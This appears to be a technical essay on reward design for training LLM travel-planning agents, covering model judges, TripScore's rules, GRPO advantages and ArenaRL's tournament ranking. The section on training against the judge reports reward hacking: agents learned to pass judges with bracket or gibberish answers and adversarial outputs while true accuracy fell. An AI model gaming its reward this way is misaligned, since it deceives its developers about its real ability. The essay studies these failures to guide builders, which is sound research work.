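The reward is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. The trajectory-level judge alone would have given this plan a 1, because ¥780 is a plausible fare and nothing in the itinerary contradicts it. The combined reward scores the plan no higher than one that sends the traveller to the wrong city.

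People wrote the rubrics for both levels, and Ning and colleagues prompt DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to apply them. The agent can take at most eight turns, the last of which is the itinerary, so one attempt needs up to eight judgements and a group of eight attempts needs up to 64. Small error rates also compound across turns. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of accurate turns, independently of one another, a faultless plan with seven tool responses passes all seven checks only 70% of the time (0.95⁷), against 86% for a plan with three.

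### Judging one tool response at a time

This design can fail when the judge lacks some of the tool results. In one case from *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents in long conversations, an agent listed the contents of a user's cryptocurrency wallet, using figures that a tool had returned earlier in the conversation. The judge received only the tool results from the current part of the conversation, so it wrongly treated the figures as fabricated. The agent's answer may still have been wrong, because a second tool had since returned an empty result and the agent did not resolve the conflict.

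A turn-level judge for travel has the same problem, because the hotel price in an itinerary won't appear in the flight results. A strict judge would therefore reject accurate plans, while a lenient one that allows for details from other searches could pass an invented hotel, which need not contradict any single response. Giving the judge all the tool responses at once would avoid this problem, but the input would be much longer.

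*trajectory-judge* (2026) measures how often judges detect different faults in agents' work. A judge that assessed only the outcome caught 34% of cases in which the agent had used the wrong tool, while a step-by-step judge built on a 14-billion-parameter model caught all of them. But the same step-by-step judge caught only 18% of unsupported claims, compared with 50% for the outcome-only judge and 100% for a step-by-step judge built on a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Checking every step therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will find invented details, so a builder has to test the particular model with planted errors, such as a wrong fare or a hotel that doesn't exist.

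The design also depends on the tools being right. In another *ToolTurns* case, a tool applied the wrong time-zone offset to a date in September. The agent gave the correct time, and the judge failed it because its answer didn't match the tool's output. Under DeepTravel's reward, an agent that corrects a timetable error could lose its reward in the same way.

Code could do some of this checking. Zhu and colleagues' agent writes its fares in labelled fields, so a program can compare them exactly with the search results. The judge would still be useful for web pages, descriptions of places and the agent's explanations.

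### Retrying failed requests

Ning and colleagues put requests on which all eight attempts fail into a buffer and add them back to training at fixed intervals, so the agent can retry them after learning from other requests. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds about 15% of the time. If training on other requests raises that chance to 10%, at least one succeeds about 57% of the time.

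Their rule discards groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1. For eight pass-or-fail rewards, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, so the rule removes only groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed.

Replay contributed little in early training but helped later. It brings back requests that failed eight times, either because they are hard or because the judge misreads them and rejects good plans. In the second case, the first plan to earn a reward may be one that fits the misreading. Annotators checked all 500 requests before training and removed invalid ones, which reduces this risk but can't prevent the judge's errors on valid requests.

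### What each part of the reward contributes

Ning and colleagues retrained their 8B agent with one component removed at a time. The first column of results below covers hard synthetic requests without extra constraints such as a budget, and the second covers 6,224 real requests from DiDi's app. The last column shows human reviewers' assessments of 50 plans for each agent.

| 8B agent | Hard synthetic requests | Real requests | Passed by humans |
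|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training only | 12.64% | 40.00% | 58% |
| Full system | 20.24% | 49.75% | 70% |
| Without trajectory-level judge | 18.24% | 26.52% | 66% |
| Without turn-level judge | 5.25% | 32.45% | 58% |
| Without replay | 8.81% | 40.00% | 66% |

The turn-level judge made the larger difference on hard synthetic requests. Without it, the agent did worse than before reinforcement learning. This is probably because a judge that can't see the tool responses can't tell an accurate fare from an invented one, so training rewards any plan that looks plausible. Removing the trajectory-level judge lowered the score by only 2 points, or about four of the 200 requests, which is well within sampling error.

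Ning and colleagues conclude that the turn-level judge matters more than the trajectory-level judge, but on real requests the agent trained without the trajectory-level judge did worst of all. One of the figures in this comparison, 32.45%, may be unreliable because it also appears as the real-request result for the variant that skipped imitation training.

The two columns of automatic results have a more basic limitation, because Ning and colleagues calculate them with the same reward system they use for training. An agent trained with both judges has therefore been trained on everything this test measures, while the others have been trained on only part of it. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the example trajectories for the imitation stage, and the reward system selected which ones to keep. If the judge misses certain errors, this could affect the examples, the reward and the final score.

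The human reviews, the only independent evidence in the table, also favour the turn-level judge, but the difference between 70% and 58% is six plans out of 50, too few to establish that this judge is better. Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. In a separate comparison, an agent trained with ordinary GRPO, which has no replay, passed 13.52% of the hard synthetic requests, nearly 5 points more than the variant without replay in the table.

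### How well the judge agrees with people

Ning and colleagues tested the judge directly by comparing its verdicts with human ones on 200 samples. The two agreed on 164 samples (82%), with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Ning and colleagues then adjusted the agreement rate to 89%.

Overall pass rates can't show whether the judge and the human reviewers passed the same plans. A builder can find out by having both label the same sample and counting how often they agree. But people also make mistakes when they compare a long plan with search results line by line, so the agreement rate isn't the same as the judge's accuracy.

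*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out what a statistical correction requires. The analyst has to know how often the human labels are wrong, and the human errors have to be independent of the judge's errors once the true answer is fixed. If reviewers make mistakes equally often on good and bad plans, the relationship is:

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Here a is the judge's accuracy and e is the reviewers' error rate. If a judge agrees with reviewers on 80% of plans, and the reviewers are wrong on 10%, the judge's accuracy is 87.5%. This calculation assumes that the judge and the reviewers make mistakes independently, which is hard to accept because a fault that a careful reader misses, such as a train that arrives too late, is often one that a model misses too. The agreement rate counts each of these shared mistakes as a success for the judge, so the corrected figure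 would be too high, and the raw agreement rate is safer to quote.

Even the raw agreement figure is hard to interpret on its own. Human reviewers passed 82% of the itineraries from DeepTravel's 32B agent, so a judge that passed every plan would have agreed with them 82% of the time. A builder needs two numbers, the share of sound plans that the judge rejects and the share of faulty plans that it accepts. Rejecting sound plans slows learning, but accepting faulty ones is more dangerous because training reinforces them.

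All of these figures depend on who the reviewers are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings from three experts, but 0.03 to 0.07 with those from five crowdworkers, even though each group's combined ratings were reliable. A panel of business travellers might likewise agree with DeepTravel's judge at a different rate than a company's own annotators would.

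A judge's agreement with human labels can also fall on new material. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune its prompt. With the same prompt, it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 software repositories.

### What happens when an agent trains against the judge

If the judge wrongly passes a type of faulty plan, that type can become common after a few hundred training updates, even if it was rare in an agreement test.

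Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect on school-level maths problems with known answers. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter judge assessed solutions without seeing the correct answer, much as DeepTravel's trajectory-level judge assesses a plan without seeing the tool responses. At the start, the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions and 22% of wrong ones. About half of the agent's early attempts were correct, so the judge was right roughly 79% of the time. After 100 steps of GRPO, it accepted 54% of wrong solutions, but the agent's accuracy on separate test problems was 61% at both the start and the end. One solution the judge accepted was correct except for the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. A judge could miss a wrong total in a travel budget in the same way.

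DeepTravel's turn-level judge has a reference to check against, but an agent can still fool a judge that has one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a small model to compare maths answers with the correct ones. On a fixed test, training raised the share of correct answers that the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. When they used this model as part of a reward, the agent's training reward jumped after about 450 iterations while its real accuracy was falling. The agent had learned to answer with a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The untrained version of the judge had scored worse on the fixed test, but the agent did not exploit it in the same way and reached a higher accuracy.

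Agents can learn to fool even a judge that, like DeepSeek-R1, generates a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that agents trained against reasoning judges scored well with a stronger judge by writing adversarial outputs. These outputs also deceived other model judges, so a second model judge may not reveal the problem.

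The human reviews give no sign that DeepTravel's agent went this far, since the 8B agent's pass rate with human reviewers rose from 58% to 70% during reinforcement learning. But those figures come from 50 plans per agent, and each run in the comparison of training algorithms lasted only 100 steps. A builder who trains for longer would need to have people check itineraries from late in training and count how many faulty ones the judge accepts.

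## Scoring quality and preference with weights learned from travel experts

DeepTravel's judge passes or fails an itinerary, so two accurate, feasible plans earn the same reward even if one would make a much better trip. TripScore, the reward that Qu and colleagues built at Trip.com, adds credit for quality and for following the traveller's preferences. They chose the weights for this credit by comparing the score with travel experts' choices between pairs of plans. TripScore covers only planning. The model makes no tool calls because its prompt already contains the candidate flights, hotels and attractions.

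### The feasibility gate

The reward has four parts:

reward = F + C + w₃ × soft + w₄ × preference

F is 1 if the plan passes four format checks. The plan must follow the required structure, use only places and transport from the supplied data, copy details such as departure times correctly, and attach each description to the right attraction. If it fails any check, for example by including an invented hotel, scoring stops and both F and the plan's reward are −3.

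C is 1 if the plan passes six commonsense checks and −1 if it fails any of them. The checks cover missing transport or lodging, the order of activities, the traveller's location, opening hours, activities scheduled during a journey, and the sequence of journeys between cities. A plan that passes the format checks but includes a closed museum scores 1 − 1 = 0 and gets no credit for quality. A plan with one commonsense fault scores the same as a plan with five.

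A feasible plan starts with a reward of 2. The soft score is a weighted average of seven quality measures, and the preference score measures how well the plan fits what the traveller asked for. Both run from 0 to 1. w₃ is 1, and w₄ is 0.1 for minimal requests with attached preferences and 1.4 for free-form requests. The highest reward is therefore 3.1 for a minimal request and 4.4 for a free-form one.

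### Seven measures of quality

Rules compute five of the measures, and a model judge rates the other two from 1 to 5. The last column shows the most each measure can add to the reward, which is its weight divided by 2.8, the sum of all seven weights.

| Measure | Scored by | Formula | Weight | Maximum contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule density | Rule | 1 − (days with under 4 or over 10 hours of activity) / days | 0.70 | 0.25 |
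| Hotel consistency | Rule | 1 − (needless hotel changes) / hotel nights | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Daytime utilisation | Rule | 1 − (days with an empty morning and afternoon) / days | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Unique attractions | Rule | 1 − (repeated attractions + 0.05 × Σ(n − 1)²) / attractions | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Location clustering | Rule | 1 − (long hops) / activities | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Iconic landmarks | Model judge | (rating − 1) / 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
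| Attraction diversity | Model judge | (rating − 1) / 4 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

A hotel change is needless if the new hotel is in the same city and within 100 kilometres of the old one. In the formula for unique attractions, n is the number of times a repeated attraction appears, so a third visit carries a larger penalty than a second. A long hop is a move between consecutive activities on the same day that ranks among the longest 20% of all distances between activities in the itinerary, so there is no fixed limit in kilometres. The scores for unique attractions and location clustering can't fall below 0.

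For landmarks, a rating of 5 means the plan includes all the classic sights, although the prompt lets the judge relax this requirement for a short trip. For diversity, a rating of 1 means more than 80% of the itinerary is too similar.

### Measures of preference

Minimal requests come with up to four preferences, and rules score all of them:

- **Budget:** the share of hotel nights in the right star class, for example three or four stars for "comfortable".
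- **Pacing:** the average over all days, where a day scores 1 if its hours of activity fall in the preferred range (six to eight for "moderate"), 0.5 if it misses by less than two hours, and 0 otherwise.
- **Attractions:** the share of attractions that match a type the traveller prefers.
- **Physical effort:** the share of days that match the preferred level.

The budget measure doesn't add up prices, so an expensive flight doesn't lower the plan's score. The effort measure gives a day one point each for hiking, a theme park or mountain climbing, and two for cycling. A day is strenuous if it scores more than two points or if there is exertion on two days in a row. A day of cycling on its own therefore counts as moderate, while two consecutive days at theme parks count as strenuous.

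Attractions have a weight of 0.2 and the other three preferences 0.6 each. Because w₄ is only 0.1, following the traveller's preferred pace adds at most 0.03 to the reward when the request states all four preferences. Schedule density, which applies the same limits of 4 and 10 hours to everyone, can add 0.25. Someone who asks for three-hour days would therefore get a lower-scoring plan if the model followed the request.

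For free-form requests, a model judge's rating of how well the plan fulfils the request replaces the four measures. The formula multiplies this rating by 0.2 and by w₄, which is 1.4, so each rating point adds 0.28 to the score, more than the whole range of schedule density. Under the prompt, the judge must give a 0 if the request contains no specific information, on the grounds that any plan would satisfy it, but the formula treats this 0 as the worst possible score. The rule therefore lowers a system's average score, though it doesn't affect GRPO if all attempts at the request get the same 0.

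### A three-day example

Suppose a traveller wants three days in Kyoto at a moderate pace, with a comfortable hotel, light physical effort and historic sites. The plan is feasible and has ten activities, all visits to attractions. The second day lasts 11 hours and the other two last seven hours each. The traveller stays in one four-star hotel for both nights, two moves between activities are long hops, and the judge rates landmarks and diversity at 4 each.

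| Measure | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule density | 2/3 | 0.467 |
| Hotel consistency | 1 | 0.500 |
| Daytime utilisation | 1 | 0.400 |
| Unique attractions | 1 | 0.200 |
| Location clustering | 0.8 | 0.560 |
| Iconic landmarks | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Attraction diversity | 0.75 | 0.150 |
| Total | | 2.352 |

The soft score is 2.352/2.8 = 0.840. For the preference score, budget and effort are both 1. Pacing is 2/3, because the long day is three hours over the preferred range, and attractions score 0.5 because five of the ten are historic sites. The weighted average is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.85. The reward is:

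2 + 1 × 0.840 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 2.92

Small changes to the plan show how the weights affect the reward. Cutting the second day to eight hours raises it by 0.09. Moving the traveller to another comfortable hotel nearby for the second night lowers it by 0.09. Putting them in a five-star hotel for both nights, against their stated budget, lowers it by only 0.03.

### How feasibility dominates a GRPO group

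Suppose GRPO samples four plans for one request. One includes a made-up hotel, one includes a closed museum, and two are feasible but differ in quality. The four plans' rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 2.38.

| Plan | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Invented hotel | −3 | −1.52 |
| Closed museum | 0 | −0.26 |
| Feasible, lower quality | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| Feasible, higher quality | 2.9 | 0.96 |

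The two feasible plans differ by 0.3, more than the entire range of schedule density, but their advantages differ by only 0.13, so training would reinforce both almost equally. This is reasonable while the model still makes many infeasible plans, because a well-paced trip is useless if its hotel doesn't exist.

The quality score matters much more when every plan in the group is feasible. For rewards of 2.5, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.9, the advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. The same 0.3 difference in reward now produces a difference of 1.90 in advantage, about 15 times as much as before.

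Such groups would have been rare at the start of Qu and colleagues' training. After supervised fine-tuning, about 68% of their 8-billion-parameter model's plans for the minimal test requests were feasible. If all requests were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain only feasible plans about 4% of the time for this model and 13% of the time for their 14-billion-parameter model. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the easier ones would produce such groups more often.

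When a developer adds several rewards together before GRPO normalises them, attempts that earn different rewards can get the same advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one attempt earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both. The paper proposes normalising each reward separately within the group, adding the results, and then rescaling the sums across the whole training batch.

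For the four plans above, this would mean normalising the feasibility scores (−3, 0, 2, 2) and the quality scores (0, 0, 0.6, 0.9) separately. The score gap between the two feasible plans would grow from 5% to 16% of the gap between the best and worst plans. Liu and colleagues found that their method outperformed GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and coding, but they did not test it on itineraries.

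Their work also supports having a gate. When one goal was much easier than another, giving the harder one a larger weight didn't always make the model prioritise it. Withholding credit for the easier goal until the model had met the harder one worked better. TripScore's gate similarly withholds credit for quality until a plan is feasible.

### How the experts' choices set the weights

Qu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o write plans for 3,000 requests. The 203 experts judged the 1,468 pairs in which both plans were feasible, and 898 of these pairs compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3. Three experts saw each pair and could choose either plan or say that neither was satisfactory. The majority vote became the label.

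Qu and colleagues then used a grid search to find the weights under which the experts' preferred plan most often got the higher score. They varied 13 parameters: the seven quality weights, the four preference weights, w₃ and w₄. With three candidate values for most parameters and seven for w₄, the grid has about 3.7 million combinations. Three of the published quality weights (0.50, 0.20 and 0.20) are not in the grid, so they presumably adjusted them later or used a finer grid.

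Both values of w₄ are at the edge of the search range (0.1 to 1.4), so the best value may lie outside it. The weight for minimal requests may be low because both plans in a pair usually followed the preferences equally well, or because the formulas failed to measure what the experts noticed. The low weight therefore doesn't prove that experts think a traveller's budget or pace is unimportant.

The experts compared only feasible plans, so their choices also provide no information about the gate, and the values −3, 0 and 2 had no effect on the fit. The choices cannot determine how large the quality score should be relative to the gate, because doubling both w₃ and w₄ leaves every pair in the same order.

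This undermines one of Qu and colleagues' robustness tests. They scaled w₃ and w₄ by the same factor and found that agreement with the experts hardly changed, but this scaling can't change the ranking of feasible plans. It does affect training: doubling both multipliers would raise the difference between the two feasible plans' advantages in the mixed group from 0.13 to 0.22. To choose the scale, a builder has to decide how much quality should count while some plans are still infeasible.

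### How closely the score matches the experts

The current version of the TripScore paper reports that the score agrees with the experts on 60.29% of pairs, while two experts agree with each other on 71.69%. The first version put the score's agreement at 60.75%, the average of five tests whose results ranged from 57.4% to 64.7%. In each test, Qu and colleagues fitted the weights on four-fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

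Qu and colleagues also resampled the full set of pairs 1,000 times and got 61.38% agreement, with a 95% confidence interval of 59.67% to 63.83%. This estimate is probably a little high if they used the same pairs to choose the weights. Sampling error alone gives a margin of about 2.5 points either side of 60.29%, so the score is clearly better than chance, though not by much.

Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the experts, and Qu and colleagues try to correct for this. They assume that each pair has one right answer among three options, and that each expert finds it with probability r and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. The expected agreement between two experts is then:

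agreement = r² + (1 − r)²/2

An agreement of 71.69% gives r = 83.9%. Applying the same reasoning to the score's 60.75%, the paper estimates that the score finds the right answer 69.5% of the time.

This estimate is probably too high. The calculation treats each label as one expert's opinion, but the labels are majority votes. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three experts would be right about 93% of the time, which lowers the estimate for the score to about 64%. The assumption of a single right answer is also doubtful, because where experts differ in taste, there is no error to correct.

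Qu and colleagues also compared TripScore with model judges that received a written rubric. The judges either scored each plan alone from 0 to 100 or chose between the two. These are the results from the first version of the paper, as percentages of agreement with the experts:

| Model | TripScore using this model as judge | Plans scored alone, ties excluded | Plans scored alone, ties included | Choice between two plans |
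|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.32 | 62.35 | 53.05 | 58.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.75 | 61.42 | 49.77 | 57.94 |
| GPT-4o | 57.94 | 53.05 | 36.15 | 53.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.48 | 51.02 | 29.76 | 51.64 |

TripScore's main advantage is that it rarely gives two plans the same score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring plans alone, agreed with the experts slightly more often than TripScore did when ties were excluded, but TripScore was clearly ahead when ties were counted. The rules also helped weaker judges more.

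The differences between the better methods are probably within the margin of error. A result of 57.94% matches 124 out of 214 pairs but no whole number out of 1,468, and most of the other figures also fit a set of about 210 pairs. If the comparison used that many, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. The judge models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### What 60% agreement means for training

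A score that ranks 60% of pairs correctly reinforces the worse plan in the other 40%. TripScore's rules make the same mistakes each time, so the errors don't cancel out over thousands of updates, as random ones partly would. For example, if experts like a long first day in a city and the density rule penalises it, every update on such a plan pushes the model the wrong way. As with any proxy, agreement with experts could also be lower for the plans that training produces.

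How well a reward works in training depends on the spread of its scores as well as on agreement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward varies little among a model's initial outputs, training is slow to improve both the reward and performance on the true goal. A more accurate reward can therefore work less well in training than a less accurate one whose scores are more spread out. TripScore's gate creates a wide gap between the scores of feasible and infeasible plans, so a model can learn feasibility quickly. Scores among feasible plans are close together. When every plan in a group is feasible, GRPO enlarges these small differences, including those caused by errors in the score.

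The signal is strong for feasibility but weak for quality. It could help choose between plans that differ a lot, such as one with a 14-hour day and one with a balanced schedule, but a rise in score from 2.8 to 2.9 doesn't necessarily mean a better trip.

### Other ways to learn a preference score

A similar project reached higher agreement without a model judge. Dev, Sen and colleagues (*From Feasibility to Desirability*, 2026) collected 2,519 comparisons of itineraries for more than 100 US cities to train a score for a travel app that works offline. Five search algorithms produced the itineraries, all of which were feasible. The score is a weighted sum of about 20 features that code can compute, including travel time, waiting time, the balance between days and the popularity of the stops.

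They fitted the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two plans' scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

If plan a scores 0.7 higher than plan b, the model predicts that people will prefer plan a 67% of the time. Fitting the model penalises a wrong prediction more when the model gave it a higher probability, whereas TripScore's search only counts how many pairs are in the right order. Fitting also avoids testing millions of combinations of weights. Dev and colleagues added common-sense constraints so that, for example, a longer travel time can never raise a plan's score.

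Their score predicted 66.5% of choices, compared with 52.2% for preferring the plan with more stops. Two annotators who judged the same 50 pairs agreed on 78%, though with so few pairs the margin of error is more than 11 points. These results aren't directly comparable with TripScore's, because the plans, annotators and available answers differed. The app's users also choose their preferences from fixed fields, so scoring never requires interpreting free text.

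Two findings are still useful for anyone building a reward signal. First, the benefit of more data levelled off at about 1,200 comparisons, which suggests that better features would help more than collecting further comparisons. TripScore, with 1,468 pairs, may have reached the same point. Second, the effect of some features depends on the traveller, so many stops can raise the score for someone who wants a packed trip and lower it for someone who wants a relaxed one. TripScore's density rule can't make this distinction.

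*TripTailor* trains its reward model without collecting votes. It fine-tunes a small language model on pairs of real itineraries with the same cities and duration, one written for the given request and the other for a similar request. The model is trained to score the first one higher, so it has to learn which plan fits which traveller. However, the training pairs include none of the bad plans that a language model might write. On 100 generated plans that people had ranked, the reward model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 54.95%, compared with 66.62% for the benchmark's model judges.

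### Why training used only the rules

When Qu and colleagues trained models with GRPO, they switched off TripScore's model judge and kept only the rules. They wanted to use the same kind of judge to evaluate the trained models, which might have learned to exploit it during training. The judge would also have slowed training, because 3,493 requests with eight attempts each produce about 28,000 itineraries per pass, and rating their landmarks and diversity would take about 56,000 judge calls.

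All the training requests were minimal, so the rules determined most of the reward. For minimal requests, the judge determines at most 0.11 of the 1.1 points that a feasible plan can earn above the gate. For free-form requests, it determines about 1.5 of 2.4 points, including all the points that depend on what the traveller wrote.

The effect appears in Qu and colleagues' rankings of planning systems. The table compares the earlier rules-only result with results for other reduced versions of the score, all given as Kendall's τ with the ranking from the full score. Each system's average covers only requests for which both it and GPT-5.4 produced feasible plans.

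| Version of the score | Minimal requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| Model judge only | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Without the four preference measures | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Without the request rating | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Without schedule density | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Without attraction diversity | 0.91 | 0.84 |

For free-form requests, removing only the request rating makes the ranking almost unrelated to the original. For minimal requests, removing the preference measures has a surprisingly large effect on the ranking, given that they can add only 0.1 to the reward. The systems' scores are so close that small contributions change their order. In the first version of the paper, 18 of the 24 combinations of model and method averaged between 2.86 and 2.94 on feasible plans.

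Some of TripScore's published averages can't come from its formula. The highest possible reward for a minimal request is 3.1, but the first version reports averages of 3.39 and 3.60 for some systems. The rules-only averages for free-form requests are 1.91 and 1.88, although every feasible plan should score at least 2. Anyone adopting TripScore should recompute the scores from the plans before relying on the rankings.

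Training with rules alone on free-form requests would be risky. Suppose a family asks for a Harry Potter trail in England, and the model produces two feasible plans. One follows the trail but has more long hops, so its clustering score is 0.6. The other is a standard sightseeing tour with a clustering score of 0.8. If everything else is equal, the standard tour scores 0.05 higher under the rules. If the judge were also used and rated the trail 5 and the tour 2, the trail would score 0.79 higher. With only these two plans in a group, GRPO with rules alone would give the standard tour an advantage of 1 and the trail −1, however small the difference in reward.

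## Ranking itineraries against each other instead of scoring them alone

TripScore's rules give the same plan the same score every time, but a model judge may rate an itinerary 8.2 on one reading and 8.5 on the next. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this noise can eventually drown out the reward. The team, from Alibaba's research lab and its map service Amap, replaces separate scores with a tournament in which a judge compares itineraries two at a time.

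### When scores bunch together

If four feasible plans deserve rewards of 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9, the standard deviation is only 0.11, so GRPO scales the rewards to advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the judge scores the second plan 0.1 too high and the third 0.1 too low, the two swap places, and training discourages the better one. The same errors would not change the order of plans that deserved rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

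Zhang and colleagues expect scores to bunch together more as training succeeds, because the policy's attempts at a request become more alike. A judge might then score all of them between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. For one request, Zhang and colleagues had the judge score each attempt in a group many times. Scores for the same attempt varied about as much as scores for different attempts.

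The real differences must have been smaller still, because the spread of scores within a group already includes the noise:

(observed spread)² = (real spread)² + (noise)²

With an observed spread of 0.10 and noise of 0.08, the real spread is 0.06. If the real differences and the noise are both normally distributed, the judge puts two plans in the right order only about 70% of the time. One request isn't enough to tell how common this is, but a builder can easily repeat the measurement before choosing a reward.

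Averaging several scores for each plan would also reduce the noise, though halving it takes four scores per plan. Ranking has to get more of the order right to help, because GRPO already spreads out any unequal scores. The argument for ranking is that a judge that sees both plans applies the same standard to each. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) offers some support from another field, multimodal reasoning. When a judge assessed the same answers repeatedly, the average variance of the rewards was 0.026 for separate scores and 0.016 for joint rankings. Consistent rewards can still be wrong, however, and Qu and colleagues found that pairwise judges matched travel experts' choices somewhat less often than the score the researchers had developed.

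### How ArenaRL compares two plans

The judge reads the request and two complete attempts, then marks each attempt from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. Three concern the path to the itinerary: breadth, relevance and detail. The other four concern the answer: relevance, feasibility, detail and clarity. The judge averages each set and combines them:

score = 0.6 × path + 0.4 × answer

Zhang and colleagues say this rubric covers the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answer. But in their prompt for travel requests, they tell the judge to score the path on the tool calls alone and ignore the analysis around them.

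The path counts for 60% of the score and the answer for 40%, which is odd for a travel product because the traveller sees only the answer. Feasibility is one of four answer criteria, so it counts for a tenth of the score. An agent could search thoroughly and earn 9 for its path, but propose an itinerary that depends on a closed museum. With 0 for feasibility and 8 for each of the other three criteria, its answer would average 6 and its total score would be 7.8. That would beat a workable plan with 7 for its path and 8 for its answer, which would score 7.4.

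Model judges also tend to favour a plan because of its position in the prompt, so ArenaRL scores each pair in both orders and adds the results. If the judge gives an extra half point to whichever plan comes first, each plan receives the bonus once and it cancels out, although random errors don't cancel in this way.

### A bracket of eight

Comparing every pair among eight plans takes 28 comparisons. ArenaRL uses 14, in two stages. In the first, the policy writes one plan by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and seven by random sampling. The judge compares each sampled plan with the greedy one, and the scores determine the seeding for the second stage. The greedy plan's score is its average over the seven comparisons.

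The second stage is a knockout. The first round pairs seed 1 with 8, 3 with 6, 4 with 5 and 2 with 7, and the two top seeds can't meet before the final. With random pairings, the two best plans could meet in the first round, and one of them would finish in the bottom half.

In the example below, seed 6 narrowly beats seed 3, the other favourites win their first matches, and seed 2 beats seed 1 in the final. The total is a plan's seeding score plus its match scores, each out of 20 because the judge scores every pair twice. It decides the order of plans that went out in the same round. The reward depends only on the final place:

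reward = 1 − (place − 1) / (number of plans − 1)

| Place | Seed | Result | Total score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Won the final | | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1 | Lost the final | | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 4 | Lost in the semi-final | 45.2 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 6 | Lost in the semi-final | 44.0 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 3 | Lost in the first round | 30.0 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 5 | Lost in the first round | 29.4 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
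| 7 | 7 | Lost in the first round | 28.0 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 8 | 8 | Lost in the first round | 26.2 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

A close match can have a large effect. Seed 3 might have lost to seed 6 by only 0.2 points, but training now discourages seed 3 and reinforces seed 6. The published algorithm awards ties to the second plan listed, which in the first round is the lower seed.

The bottom half of the table also depends less on direct comparison than the method's description suggests. The four first-round losers were never compared with each other, so they are ranked by scores the judge gave them against different itineraries, which brings back some of the problem the tournament was meant to solve.

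### Results on Open-Travel

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built Open-Travel, a set of Chinese-language travel requests with 2,600 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 1,626 requests for reinforcement learning and 250 for testing. The test requests are split equally among five tasks: routes with several stops, comparisons of transport, searches for nearby places, one-day trips and multi-day trips. Only the last two ask for a full itinerary. Amap's services supply the place and route results, but a language model makes up the flight and train results. Two attempts at the same request could therefore receive different fares unless the developer stores the responses.

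An agent's score is its win rate against reference attempts by strong closed models, leaving out ties. The first experiment compared five tournament formats with groups of eight:

| Format | How it works | Comparisons for eight plans | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning only | 0 | 16.4% |
| Anchor | Compares each plan with the greedy one | 7 | 27.8% |
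| Swiss system | Pairs plans with equal records for three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Removes a plan after two defeats | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Uses the bracket described above | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | Compares every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination came within 0.4 points of round-robin with half the compute. It beat round-robin by about three points on place searches and one-day trips, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to seeding. With only 50 requests per task, those leads could easily be chance. Sampling error on the overall means is also about three points, so the experiment supports using seeded elimination but doesn't prove that it is better than double elimination.

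In the main experiment, ArenaRL reached 41.8% with groups of 16 attempts, while GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4%, the same as supervised fine-tuning alone. The 32.5% in the comparison of formats came from the same ArenaRL method with groups of eight. A larger group gives the policy more chances to produce a good plan, and the win rate on one-day trips rose from 34.9% to 58.0%. Even groups of two reached a mean of 20.8%.

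A win rate of 41.8% still means the judges preferred the reference attempt in most cases. On multi-day trips, which the fine-tuning examples did not include, ArenaRL won only 21.0% of the time.

### How much of the gain comes from comparison

The comparison with GRPO changes both the scoring method and what the judge reads. GRPO's judge read only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also read the tool calls, which carry 60% of the weight in its rubric. The test judges assessed both, so GRPO, unlike ArenaRL, was trained on only part of what the test measures.

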